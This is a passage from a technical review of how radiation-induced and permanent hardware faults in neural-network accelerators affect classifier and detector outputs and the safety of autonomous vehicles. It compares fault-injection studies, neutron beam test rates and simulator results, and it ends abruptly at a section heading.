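Jonckers and colleagues attribute LeNet's higher sensitivity on photographs mainly to its lower accuracy, since a less accurate network often has narrow margins between its scores. The experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of task difficulty, because both changed together. Narrow margins may also help explain ConvNet's fragility in the 2017 study, since ConvNet classifies the same collection of photographs.

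These results qualify the early finding of Neggaz and colleagues that processing elements are fairly tolerant. They may be tolerant on average, as Tonetto and colleagues' simulations suggest, because most flips hit less sensitive registers or low bits. But an engineer who relied on that average could overlook the accumulators. Jonckers and colleagues found that the 32-bit registers inside the array became less sensitive as the array grew, so results from a very small array may exaggerate the risk in a commercial chip.

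### Stuck circuits in a systolic array

A soft error in an accumulator usually spoils one sum, but a stuck bit there can spoil sums in every layer and on every image. In *High-level Modeling of Manufacturing Faults in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, Kundu, Soyyiğit and colleagues used a mathematical model of a 4-by-4 systolic array with 4-bit weights and activations to calculate the probability, over all possible inputs, that a single stuck bit would make the output wrong.

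A bit stuck at 1 in a unit's adder can do more damage than its own value suggests. Healthy units output zero when they have nothing to compute, but the faulty unit puts out the value of the stuck bit at every clock tick. These values travel down the column and add up at the bottom. If the correct sum has a 0 in that position, the total error is

(2N − r + 1) × 2^b,

where N is the number of neurons in the layer, r is the faulty unit's row counted from the bottom and b is the position of the stuck bit. For a layer with four neurons and a fault in bit 5 of the bottom unit, the error is 8 × 32 = 256, although the bit itself is worth only 32. The largest correct sum of four products is 900. In an array with 256 rows, the size of the array in Google's Tensor Processing Unit, the same formula gives an error of up to 512 times the bit's value. Even a unit that a small layer doesn't use can corrupt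 the result if it sits above the units in use.

In this model, the probability of an error rose steadily as the number of layers increased from one to five. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that the deeper networks were less sensitive to soft errors in buffers. The two results are compatible because each layer after a soft error is another chance to absorb it, while a chip that reuses the same array for every layer adds a permanent fault again each time. Kundu and colleagues also counted any difference in the output as an error, even if the top-ranked class would have stayed the same. They supported the model with tests on a digit-recognition network, but a 4-by-4 array is too small to predict failure rates for a real chip.

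### Stuck bits in the weights

In their 2020 comparison of number formats, Ruospo and colleagues held single bits in LeNet's weights at the wrong value for all the test images. The weights lie between −0.6 and 0.6. The table compares how often a fault in the first layer was "unsafe", meaning that it changed the answer or shifted the confidence by more than 5%. The 18-bit format is the reference.

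| Weight format | Integer bits | Accuracy lost without a fault (percentage points) | Unsafe faults relative to the 18-bit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit fixed-point | 15 | 0 | about 150 times |
| 16-bit fixed-point | 7 | 0.18 | about 100 times |
| 32-bit floating-point | none | 0 | about 12 times |
| 6-bit fixed-point | 1 | 2.96 | about 6 times |
| 10-bit fixed-point | 1 | 0 | about 2 times |
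| 18-bit fixed-point | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formats with many integer bits did worst because LeNet's weights never need those bits. The 10-bit format was about 70 times less sensitive than the 32-bit fixed-point format, with no loss of accuracy. It also takes less than a third of the memory, so fewer cells can fail. But with only six bits, each remaining bit matters more, and the network itself becomes less accurate.

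In the floating-point version, stuck bits in the convolutional layers were about twice as likely to be unsafe as those in the fully connected layers. In the 2017 experiments with flips in latches, by contrast, the fully connected layers were more sensitive. Ruospo and colleagues suggest that a permanent fault in an early layer disturbs the whole feature extraction process. Weight reuse probably matters too, since a stuck bit in a kernel weight affects every position in the image.

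This ordering of the layers doesn't hold for every network. Ruospo and colleagues found that in Tiny YOLO, only the first convolutional layer stood out. One of their seven test images shows several overlapping horses, and with a fault the network reported a single sheep instead. Faults in the first layer were unsafe about ten percentage points more often on this image than on the others. Seven images are too few to say how common such scenes are.

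### Wear and low voltage

Neutrons can cause stuck bits as well as bit flips. In the memory that Luza and colleagues irradiated, stuck bits were about half as common as single flips (0.20 versus 0.39 FIT per megabit), and some disappeared during the test. Bits may also get stuck when a chip runs at a very low voltage to save energy. Toca-Díaz et al. (2024) studied how such faults in on-chip memories affect CNN accuracy, and caution that conventional error-correcting codes offer only limited coverage of permanent faults.

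Ageing is harder to study. Ranjbar, Klemme and colleagues warn that smaller transistors often age faster, which leads to permanent faults. Before a worn circuit fails completely, it may slow down, so that a result sometimes arrives after the clock tick that should have captured it. Whether this happens can depend on temperature, voltage and the numbers the circuit is processing. The stuck-bit experiments on LeNet, Tiny YOLO and the systolic array represent the final stage of wear but not this intermittent one. They also don't show how many faults a chip will develop after, say, ten years in a car.

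### Are neural networks naturally resilient?

In their 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues compile studies of temporary hardware faults and conclude that CNNs are "naturally highly resilient". This supports engineers' long-held assumption that neural networks tolerate hardware faults well because they spread their computation over many similar parts. But Li and colleagues partly reject that assumption, crediting their 2017 paper with showing that a single temporary fault can cause a safety violation. The two findings are compatible because resilience here describes how often a fault does harm, not how bad the result can be.

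In nearly all the compiled results, less than 1% of injected errors changed the network's output. The share was between 0.15% and 0.8% in 8-bit image classifiers, and about 0.1% in two networks that steer a car using 32-bit fixed-point numbers. The studies used different fault models, so the differences between networks mean little.

The claim that neural networks are naturally resilient is therefore well supported when one flipped bit affects one image and the number format has little unused range. The claim is much weaker for faults in high exponent bits, wide accumulators and final scores. A network can also appear resilient merely because most of its bits are low-order.

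The chance of a changed answer grows as bit flips accumulate. Suppose each flip has a 0.15% chance of changing the answer, as in the 8-bit LeNet, and the chances are independent. After 100 flips, the probability of a changed answer is 1 − 0.9985^100, or about 14%. Accumulation matters mainly for weights, which can collect flips until the computer reloads them.

Permanent faults can do little damage on average even when a few of them are severe. In Bellarmino and colleagues' tests of ResNet18, 5% of weight faults did nearly all the damage. A car with one of those faults would have a nearly useless classifier until someone repaired it or reloaded the weights.

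A particle that strikes logic instead of a stored number can corrupt many values at once. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* reports that the object detector YOLOv3, running on a graphics processor in a neutron beam, had a misdetection rate 8.66 times as high as the rate estimated by single-bit injection. Injecting more complex error patterns taken from circuit simulations gave a result very close to the beam measurement.

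## What failure rates have real chips shown under neutron beams?

In published beam tests, soft errors silently corrupted a network's output at rates from about 34 to more than 700 FIT. Most of these corruptions were tolerable, meaning they changed some output numbers but not the chosen class or the detected objects. On some chips, fewer than one silent corruption in a thousand was critical, meaning it changed the class or the objects. FIT values in this section are for sea level unless otherwise stated.

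### Graphics processors with and without error correction

Nvidia's K40 and V100 are data-centre GPUs, so tests on them are only indirect evidence about chips in cars. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* reports tests of two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and the image classifier ResNet on the K40, each with the chip's error-correcting code (ECC) on and off. ECC stores extra check bits that let the chip correct one flipped bit in a word of memory and detect two. The V100 ran a newer detector, YOLOv3, only with ECC on, because its main memory is too close to the processor to keep out of the beam.

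Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam. The researchers published no error counts and normalised the failure rates to protect business-sensitive information, so their results show which configuration fails more often but not its absolute rate in FIT. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times as many silent corruptions as YOLO.

For the detectors, an error was critical if it removed an object, added one that wasn't there or gave one the wrong label. Without ECC, 8% of YOLOv1's silent corruptions and 5% of Faster R-CNN's were critical. With ECC, the shares rose to 61% and 25%, because ECC removed many tolerable errors but few critical ones.

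It is less clear how many silent corruptions ECC removed. The study states that ECC made them 21% less frequent for YOLOv1, but a shorter version, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), gives the rate with ECC as 21% of the rate without it. The shorter version is more plausible. Suppose YOLOv1 has 100 silent corruptions without ECC, of which 8 are critical. With ECC, 61% of the remaining corruptions are critical. If 21 remain, that is about 13, which could differ from 8 by chance. If 79 remain, it is about 48, and ECC would have multiplied the critical corruptions by six.

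### One neutron, many wrong numbers

ECC protects the GPU's memories but not its computing or scheduling circuits. A GPU runs threads, the parts of a program that execute in parallel, in groups of 32, so a single bit flip in the scheduler can corrupt the results of a whole group.

The researchers also irradiated GPUs running only matrix multiplication, which makes up 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks. Most of the corrupted results contained more than one wrong number. Some had errors along a row or column, and others had a rectangular block of errors. Errors were too rare for two neutrons striking at once to explain this. ECC corrected most of the single errors and the row or column errors, but the blocks remained, and these are potentially the most harmful to a network.

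The researchers then injected four kinds of fault into YOLOv3, 2,000 of each. A single bit flip changed the output of the 32-bit version in 2.9% of cases. Putting a random number into all 32 threads of a group caused a critical error in 50.1% of cases. Putting in zeros instead changed the output in 4.0%, so the size of the wrong numbers matters as well as how many there are.

In the 32-bit version, a mixture of fault types came close to the beam result, while single flips fell far short. In the 16-bit version, the mixture produced 3.53 times as many critical errors as single flips. These results are good evidence that single flips are too mild a model for a GPU. The close match with the beam is less convincing, because the researchers injected faults only on images for which the beam had already caused a critical error, and such images may be unusually easy to disturb.

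### Why researchers count crashes separately

Adding the crash and silent corruption rates together would hide how many failures a watchdog timer can catch, since it can catch a crash but not a silent corruption. The total would also hide the effect of ECC. When ECC finds two flipped bits in a word, it can't correct them, so it stops the program, turning a possible silent corruption into a crash.

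Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, measured the rates of silent corruptions and crashes for a range of programs. With ECC off, silent corruptions were on average 1.2 times as common as crashes on the K40 and 4.1 times as common on the newer GPUs. With ECC on, crashes were 2.2 times as common as silent corruptions on the K40 and 2.7 times as common on the newer GPUs. YOLOv3 on the K40 had 5.1 times as many crashes as silent corruptions even with ECC off. Some crashes came from corrupted memory addresses or failed communication between the GPU and its host computer.

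System crashes still matter in a moving vehicle because restarting takes time. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* reports that an AMD board in another beam test needed 38 seconds to restart and prepare for the next image. A car at 100 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that time.

### Google's Coral TPU

The Coral TPU is a small accelerator that multiplies 8-bit integers in a systolic array and has no error correction in its input buffers. In *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units* (2022), Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues irradiated four of these chips for a total of 241 hours, with the host computer outside the beam. They called an error critical if it changed the number or classes of detected objects, or if a detected box overlapped the expected one by less than half.

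The two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and Inception v4, had silent-corruption rates of 219 and 235 FIT. The paper's text gives about 270 FIT for ResNet-50, but the cross-section in its chart corresponds to 219. The two object detectors, MobileDet and MobileNet v2, each had a rate of about 715 FIT. Detectors also output the position and size of every box, which are more sensitive to faults than class scores.

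The critical rates were far lower and differed much more between networks. Only 0.11% of ResNet-50's silent corruptions were critical (0.24 FIT), because its answer depends on just the highest few of its 1,000 scores. The share was 0.69% for MobileNet (4.9 FIT) and 4.73% for MobileDet (34 FIT). MobileDet has half as many output values as MobileNet, so each one matters more.

Retraining MobileNet to recognise 14 kinds of object instead of 90 lowered its silent-corruption rate to between 408 and 429 FIT. Rech Junior and colleagues therefore recommend training a network only on the classes it needs. However, a version with two classes had about 600 FIT, so the number of classes can't fully explain the rate.

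Errors in the TPU were also milder than those in GPUs. When the chip ran a single convolution, between 52% and 74% of the corrupted results had only one wrong number. In 91% of all corrupted results, the error was one step on the 8-bit scale, for example 81 instead of 80. The TPU multiplies matrices with one instruction in a fixed array, so an error has fewer ways to spread than in a GPU, which uses a long sequence of instructions. Findings about GPU errors that corrupt several values may therefore not apply to dedicated accelerators.

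### Vision transformers on the same chip

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with all the others, using parallel units called attention heads. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six of these networks and counted an error as critical if it changed the class the network assigned.

The number of heads affected the rate of silent corruptions much more than their size did. ViT-16, with 16 large heads, had 5.31 times as many as ViT-8, with eight smaller ones, but single heads of the two sizes had similar rates when irradiated. ViT-16 is also more accurate (97% against 93%), so choosing ViT-8 would reduce silent corruptions but increase ordinary mistakes. A third network, which uses convolutions to prepare the patches, had the lowest rate, and ViT-8's was 1.71 times as high.

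Coelho and colleagues irradiated parts of the networks separately to find out where the critical errors came from. They recorded the corrupted results and fed them into the complete network. The transformer layers, which do most of the computing, failed most often, but those failures rarely changed the predicted class. Errors in the first step, which turns the image into patches, changed it in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16.

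### Slow neutrons

Beam tests usually count neutrons with energies above 10 million electronvolts. Thermal neutrons, which have less than about half an electronvolt, can also flip bits. They have too little energy to disturb a circuit by collision, but a boron-10 nucleus can capture one and split into fragments that release enough charge to cause an error. Manufacturing leaves boron-10 in some chips, and makers rarely disclose how much.

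Rech Junior and colleagues found that when the Coral TPU ran the two object detectors, its cross-section was on average about 25 times smaller for thermal neutrons than for fast ones. If equal numbers of both kinds reached the chip, thermal neutrons would add about 30 FIT to MobileDet's 713. For a simple convolution, the cross-section was only about five times smaller, but the thermal test used a smaller convolution than the fast test. Smaller convolutions give fewer errors, so the difference at equal size may be less than fivefold.

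The number of thermal neutrons also depends on the surroundings, because materials like water and concrete slow fast neutrons down. A laboratory can measure a chip's sensitivity to thermal neutrons, but it can't state a failure rate without knowing where the chip will operate.

### Fewer bits and more parallel circuits on FPGAs

A neutron that flips a bit in an FPGA's configuration memory changes the circuit itself until that memory is rewritten. Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability of…*, built the same small digit-recognition network in three number formats. All three versions were 95% accurate. They counted an error as critical if the chip misread one of 100 images it had classified correctly without the beam.

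The 8-bit version completed over six times as many runs between failures as the 32-bit version. It used 64% less of the chip, which gave neutrons a smaller target, and it was also faster. Its cross-section was 72% smaller, so it would have about 3.6 times fewer silent corruptions per hour of operation. The hourly figure is more useful for a camera that delivers a fixed number of images per second. When Libano and colleagues repeated a failed image, the error always came back, so it must have been in stored bits, which can flip even when the circuit is idle.

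| Format | Silent corruptions relative to 32-bit | Critical share | Critical errors relative to 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| 16-bit floating-point | 0.78 | 18% | about 2 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.28 | 15% | about 0.6 |

The 16-bit version had fewer silent corruptions than the 32-bit one but about twice as many critical errors. A larger share of its bits are sign or exponent bits, where a flip does the most harm.

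Whether failures are counted per run or per hour also matters for Libano and colleagues' advice to make accelerators as parallel as possible. On a newer FPGA, their fully parallel design was 133 times as sensitive to neutrons as a design with one processing element per layer. It was also over 1,000 times as fast, so it completed more than seven times as many runs between failures. In a car that processes 30 images per second with either design, the parallel one would fail 133 times as often.

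### AMD's deep-learning processing unit

AMD's deep-learning processing unit (DPU) is a ready-made CNN accelerator for FPGAs. Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues (2023), in *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation*, tested it with an 8-bit ResNet-50 on a chip that also contains ordinary processor cores. The DPU made 5,985 classifications in about three hours of beam time. Of these, 2,886 had tolerable errors, 46 gave the wrong class and 89 ended in a crash.

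The 46 critical errors correspond to 10.8 FIT and the crashes to 20.8 FIT. Tolerable and critical errors together amount to 686 FIT of silent corruption. But the researchers had switched off the circuit that repairs the FPGA's configuration memory, so flipped bits accumulated. With the circuit on, almost every run would have been free of flips in that memory, because the circuit can repair about 1,700 flips per minute and the beam caused about eight.

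One bit flip may also have caused errors in several runs in a row. The 2023 paper states that the board restarted after every error, even a tolerable one, but 2,886 restarts of 38 seconds each would have taken 30 hours. According to the first report on the experiment, only critical errors and timeouts triggered a restart. The 686 FIT figure is therefore a rate of wrong runs, and the rate of separate faults could be much lower.

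### A boat on Lake Titicaca

Obstacle detectors for unmanned boats also run on ordinary processors. In *Assessment of Radiation-Induced Soft Error on Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, Fleck, Pereira and colleagues recorded 77 failures from silent corruption in such a detector, including missed obstacles and detections of objects that did not exist. When the program divided its work among several cores, its silent-corruption rate was 34.3 FIT at sea level and 308.6 FIT at Lake Titicaca, about 3,800 metres up in the Andes.

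The chip is equally sensitive in both places, but nine times as many neutrons reach it at the lake because there is less air above to absorb them. The neutron flux also increases with latitude, because the Earth's magnetic field deflects more cosmic rays near the equator than near the poles. At 40,000 feet and high latitudes, the flux is about 500 times that at sea level in New York, according to Agiakatsikas and colleagues.

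At that altitude, the DPU would have a silent corruption or a crash about once every four months of continuous operation. Counting only critical errors and crashes, the interval is 87 months, or about 63,000 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each carrying one such chip and flying ten hours a day, the chips would have about 58 of these failures a year.

### How far can the rates be compared?

The table gives sea-level rates in FIT where the published data allow it. "Normalised" marks results that show only relative rates. For those, the column on critical errors gives only the share of silent corruptions that were critical.

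| Chip and network | Silent corruptions | Critical errors | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD DPU, ResNet-50 | 686 | 10.8 (1.6%) | 20.8 |
| Coral TPU, ResNet-50 | 219 | 0.24 (0.11%) | 7.3 |
| Coral TPU, Inception v4 | 235 | 0.14 (0.06%) | 8.1 |
| Coral TPU, MobileNet v2 | 716 | 4.9 (0.69%) | 6.0 |
| Coral TPU, MobileDet | 713 | 34 (4.73%) | 7.8 |
| Multi-core processor, boat detector | 34.3 | – | – |
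| K40 GPU, YOLOv1, ECC off | normalised | 8% | normalised |
| K40 GPU, YOLOv1, ECC on | normalised | 61% | normalised |
| K40 GPU, Faster R-CNN, ECC off | normalised | 5% | normalised |
| K40 GPU, Faster R-CNN, ECC on | normalised | 25% | normalised |
| V100 GPU, YOLOv3, 32-bit, ECC on | normalised | 27% | normalised |
| V100 GPU, YOLOv3, 16-bit, ECC on | normalised | 21% | normalised |

ResNet-50 ran on two of these chips, and its critical rate was about 45 times as high on the DPU as on the Coral TPU. Much of the gap may come from the disabled repair circuit, so the result doesn't show that FPGAs in general are 45 times worse. The crash rates aren't directly comparable either, because the DPU's processor cores were in the beam and could crash, whereas the Coral's host computer and driver software were outside it. The failure rate of a real product using the Coral would also include the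 host's failures.

Some of the lowest rates are based on very few events. Rech Junior and colleagues don't give error counts for each network, but if they divided the beam time evenly among their 16 test programs, Inception v4 had about 3,900 silent corruptions, of which 0.06%, or two or three, were critical. With two events, the 95% confidence interval for the count runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true rate could be from about 0.02 to 0.5 FIT. The 46 critical errors on the DPU give a narrower range of 7.9 to 14.4 FIT.

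A small number of failures can also make a comparison unreliable, as the boat study shows. Fleck and colleagues report that the detector was 16.4% more resilient when it used several cores instead of one. If the 77 failures were split about evenly between the two versions, each count of about 38 has an interval of roughly 27 to 52. The multi-core rate of 34.3 FIT could then be anywhere from 24 to 47 FIT, which includes the single-core rate of about 40.

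### Newer chips

There appears to be no public neutron failure rate for a network running on Nvidia's Orin, a family of chips for cars and robots. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) describes how Nvidia measures its chips' soft-error rates at ChipIr and gives the results to customers. Carmakers may therefore have figures that outside researchers lack, although a rate of flipped bits alone wouldn't show how often a particular network gives a wrong answer.

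Recent public work has concentrated on space. G-RADNEXT Workshop's *Session Program* (2025) lists a talk on Orin behind shielding in proton and heavy-ion beams. Brown's *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal* (May 2026) reports a proton test of YOLO on a newer AMD chip that also has a space-grade version. Before the test, Brown injected random faults into the chip's configuration memory, and up to 9% of them caused a hang or a silent corruption. Protons of a suitable energy are a reasonable substitute for atmospheric neutrons, but estimating a failure rate for a road or an airliner would still require converting the results to the particles found there.

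## When does a wrong output become a danger?

A detector's wrong output endangers people only if the vehicle acts on it for long enough, or at a moment when even a brief mistake could cause harm. Several programs run between the detector and the brakes, and each can correct or ignore some errors. Researchers have to test the whole vehicle, usually in a simulator, to measure how often an error still affects how it drives.

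### Losing a pedestrian for one image or thirty

Suppose a car at 50 km/h is braking for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Its camera delivers 30 images per second, and a fault removes the pedestrian from one of them. The tracker, a program that follows objects from image to image, carries the pedestrian's last known position forward. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, therefore still plans to brake. Even if one plan is wrong, the controller, which turns plans into throttle, brake and steering commands, smooths out sudden changes.

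If the pedestrian stays missing, the tracker eventually drops the object and the planner treats the road as clear. How long the car can afford this depends on what Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, call the safety potential:

δ = d_safe − d_stop.

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop, so the margin δ is 14 metres. Without braking, the car covers that margin in one second, or 30 images, so each lost image reduces it by about half a metre. If the pedestrian instead steps out from behind a van 17 metres ahead, the margin is only one metre. Two or three lost images then use it up, and the tracker has no earlier position to carry forward. The fault-tolerant time interval therefore depends on the scene.

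### Random faults and searched faults

Jha and colleagues tested two complete driving systems in simulators, Nvidia's DriveAV on three motorway routes and Baidu's Apollo on three urban routes. They counted it as a hazard if the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or strayed more than 80 centimetres from the centre of its lane.

Researchers flipped one or two random bits in the result of a GPU instruction in each of 2,400 runs of DriveAV. About 1.9% of these faults changed a throttle, brake or steering command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, but none caused a hazard. The true share of such faults that cause a hazard is therefore below about 0.125%, with 95% confidence. If a chip had 400 FIT of these soft errors, at most 0.5 FIT would cause hazards on these routes. However, the routes were ordinary, and the researchers left out memory faults because they assumed that error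 correction protects the memories.

Jha and colleagues attribute the result partly to speed. Production systems compute new outputs 60 to 100 times per second, so they soon replace a wrong one. Overlapping sensors and smoothing also help, and the car has plenty of room in most scenes.

They then searched for the exceptions by corrupting one value in Apollo's software for one scene, meaning one camera image, instead of flipping bits. For example, they set the throttle to maximum or deleted an obstacle. With 41 corruptions and 2,400 scenes, each route has 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them all would take 615 days. The researchers therefore used drives with and without faults to train a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the quantities in a system depend on each other. For each possible fault, the network predicts the car's next speed and position. The fault counts as critical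 if a positive δ would become zero or negative.

In less than four hours, this method found 561 critical faults on the three urban routes. When the researchers simulated them, 460 caused hazards, and 95% of those were accidents involving a pedestrian. All the critical faults occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes, typically when the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. The method found none on a route where no other vehicle drove ahead of or behind the car.

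About 5,000 random experiments over several weeks produced no hazards. This is a good reason to search for dangerous faults, but it doesn't show that random testing misses hundreds of dangerous bit flips. Deleting an obstacle is a much harsher fault than flipping a random bit, and the study doesn't measure how often a flip would delete one. Even among the harsh faults, the search found only about one in 640 to be dangerous.

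Repetition made faults more dangerous too. In one run, DriveAV received a maximum-throttle command in 30 consecutive scenes and then braked to offset the extra speed. In another run with 30 such commands, the car had too little time to stop. Apollo became unsafe after 20 such commands.

### Counting corrupted images

Simulating a whole vehicle takes minutes per fault, so a quicker measure based on the detector's output would be useful. The usual measure, average precision, pools the objects from all images and ranks them by confidence. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hardware faults that matter* that average precision is misleading for safety because it can't distinguish one image with a hundred false objects from a hundred images with one each. They propose instead measuring the share of images in which a fault changes the number of false or missed objects without producing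 an infinite or undefined value, which software could easily detect.

One study tested the detectors YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with 32-bit floating-point numbers. It used 1,000 images from each of up to three collections, one of everyday photographs and two of street scenes, and injected 50,000 random bit flips into activations and weights. Flips in activations corrupted the output for 0.4% to 1.8% of images, and flips in weights corrupted it for 1.5% to 4.2%.

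Average precision was a poor guide to how many images the faults corrupted. For YOLOv3 on one set of street scenes, weight faults reduced it from 89.4% to 34.4% although they corrupted only about 3% of the images, because the detector reported many false objects with high confidence in those images. For Faster R-CNN, average precision changed by less than one percentage point, yet weight faults corrupted 1.5% to 1.8% of the images. In the corrupted images, the detector missed between 10% and 30% of the objects it had found without the fault. An engineer who relied on average precision could therefore overlook a fault that makes the detector miss pedestrians.

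The image-wise measure better reflects danger on the road, but it still counts a missed parked car in the distance the same as a missed child in front of the bumper. It also counts false and missed objects equally, although false objects typically cause needless braking and missed ones a collision. Qutub and colleagues therefore also report how much of the image the errors cover. In one collection of street scenes, weight faults in YOLOv3 produced false objects that covered an average of 81% of a corrupted image.

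### Errors that outlast the tracker

A tracker can compensate when a detector briefly misses an object, but a permanent fault affects every image. Qutub and colleagues held single exponent bits in YOLOv3 at 1 while it processed a street video of 126 images, about four seconds long. They injected 1,000 such faults into the weights and 1,000 into the activations. A simple tracker counted a false object as persistent if it appeared in roughly the same place in 10 of the last 15 images, a span of about half a second.

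When the results are scaled to all 32 bit positions, an estimated 3% of stuck bits in weights and 1.8% of those in activations create persistent false objects. When the highest exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, persistent false objects appeared in 96% of cases and covered more than four fifths of the image. The results come from a single four-second video, so they can't show how common such errors would be on the road, but they do show that tracking alone can't remove them.

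Soft errors can persist too. For *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), Memon, Graczyk and colleagues ran a small image classifier on an FPGA board in a proton beam. In one block of 100 images, the first 61 answers were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds, so the error lasted about 0.9 seconds. It might have continued for much longer, but the observation ended when the test program reloaded the accelerator on schedule. The operating system's log, a limited memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. Memon and colleagues recorded only two events with wrong answers, too few to estimate a reliable rate.

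In a complete driver-assistance system, a few persistent errors can be disastrous if they hit the wrong weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, connected the open-source system OpenPilot to the driving simulator CARLA. They flipped two bits in the weights of its network and left them wrong. Each method of choosing the bits and the moment had 400 one-minute runs:

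| Bits | Moment of the fault | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |
| Found by search | random | 31% | 68% | 80.5% |
| Found by search | risky | 42.25% | 76% | 85.5% |

Without a fault, the car also left its lane in 1% of runs, so random flips made almost no difference. Which bits were flipped mattered far more than when. One reason is that a flipped weight is still wrong when a risky moment arrives, whereas the faults in Apollo lasted only one scene. The "random" moments were also fairly risky, because they fell in a period when the car was travelling fast and closing on the vehicle ahead.

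Zhao and colleagues chose double bit flips because standard error-correcting memory can detect but not correct two flips in the same memory word. However, they placed the flips at random across the network, so the two would nearly always fall in different words, where the memory would correct both. The results therefore apply best to memory without error correction.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between random and selected flips in networks that control a robot arm by turning images and instructions into movements. The networks store their weights as 8-bit integers. With 300 random flips, a simulated robot completed 80% of its tasks, compared with 88% without faults. A real arm completed 16 of 20 tasks with software-emulated random flips and 14 of 20 without any, a difference that could easily be chance. With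 100 selected flips, the real arm completed none. Stray particles don't select bits, so the searches by both teams show how much harm a few flips can do but not how likely that harm is.

### Faults after the detector

A fault late in the chain from perception to control is more likely to affect the vehicle, because fewer steps remain that could absorb it. In *VAP* (2024), Wan, Gan and colleagues injected bit flips into the open-source driving software Autoware and checked whether its final output changed. It changed in 20% of cases for faults in the program that follows the planned path and in 80% for faults in the last program before the vehicle. Faults in perception had an effect much less often. In a simulated drone, at most 3.6% of missions failed after a fault in any one perception program, and the average failure rate for planning and control was more than twice the average for perception.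 A mission failed if the drone hit something or could not reach its destination on one battery charge. *MAVFI* (2021) also uses mission success, along with flight time, to measure the effects of faults in drones.

Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report a similar order for driving software that ran on Nvidia Jetson computers connected to a simulator. Bit flips did the least harm in perception, more in planning and the most in control. Yuan and Kurdahi also dropped camera images at random. With 2% of images missing, the car completed 87.5% of its overtaking manoeuvres. With 10% missing, it completed only 55% of them, but still completed 94% of its runs behind another vehicle. They give no success rate with all images present, so the exact loss is unknown, but the steep decline in overtaking between 2% and 10% suggests that tracking offers much less protection when the traffic around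 a car is changing quickly.

This order also helps explain why selected flips affected OpenPilot so badly. Its network predicts the car's own path as well as the surrounding objects, so its errors skip some of the steps that would protect against a separate detector's errors.

### Hardware faults and the network's own mistakes

A planner reacts the same way to an undetected pedestrian whether a flipped bit or poor training caused the miss. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) therefore study perception errors without modelling their causes. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and injected errors between perception and control in 9,661 of them. Missed vehicles, blind regions, false objects, delays and errors in the angle of detected objects all made collisions significantly more likely.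 A linear shift in the position of detected objects reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions.

A network's own mistakes can be far more frequent than critical errors caused by radiation. At 30 images per second, a network processes 108,000 images per hour. If it misses a pedestrian in one image per million, it makes about 0.1 such mistakes per hour, or 10^8 FIT. That miss rate is optimistic, since a test of 10,000 images with no errors could only support a rate about 300 times higher. In the beam test of Google's Coral TPU, the worst detector had a critical error rate of 34 FIT, about three million times lower than the 10^8 FIT from missed pedestrians.

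This comparison makes the network look worse than it is. If its misses were independent, a tracker would bridge nearly all of them, since the chance of missing the same pedestrian in ten consecutive images would be 1 in 10^60. But misses cluster on hard inputs, such as a person under an umbrella in poor light. If they came in runs of 30 images, the same miss rate would mean far fewer separate incidents, about one every 280 hours (3.6 million FIT), but each would last long enough to matter.

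The comparison also understates the risk from hardware faults. A FIT value counts a fault once, even if it spoils many images, and the beam rates leave out permanent faults from wear. A hardware fault can also occur on a clear day with a pedestrian in plain view. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer can keep a system from operating in low sun if its network fails in those conditions, but such restrictions can't prevent a random bit flip.

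Counting wrong images per hour makes the two more comparable. The table assumes one-hour trips, so a fault that lasts until the next restart affects 30 minutes on average, or 54,000 images. The last two rows use Tiny YOLO's 282 million weight bits, without error correction, and the 20.49 FIT per megabit from the Eyeriss study. They also assume that a flipped weight corrupts 3% of images, roughly the middle of Qutub and colleagues' range.

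| Cause | Faults per billion hours | Wrong images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own misses, one per million images | – | 0.11 |
| Critical errors in the beam test, one image each | 34 | 0.00000003 |
| The same errors, each lasting until restart | 34 | 0.002 |
| Flipped weights at sea level | 5,500 | 0.009 |
| Flipped weights at 40,000 feet | 2.5 million | 4 |

The third row is a deliberately pessimistic case, because many soft errors disappear after one image. The last row is an average over rare but long disturbances, with about one flip every 390 hours.

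### Are hardware faults a minor term?

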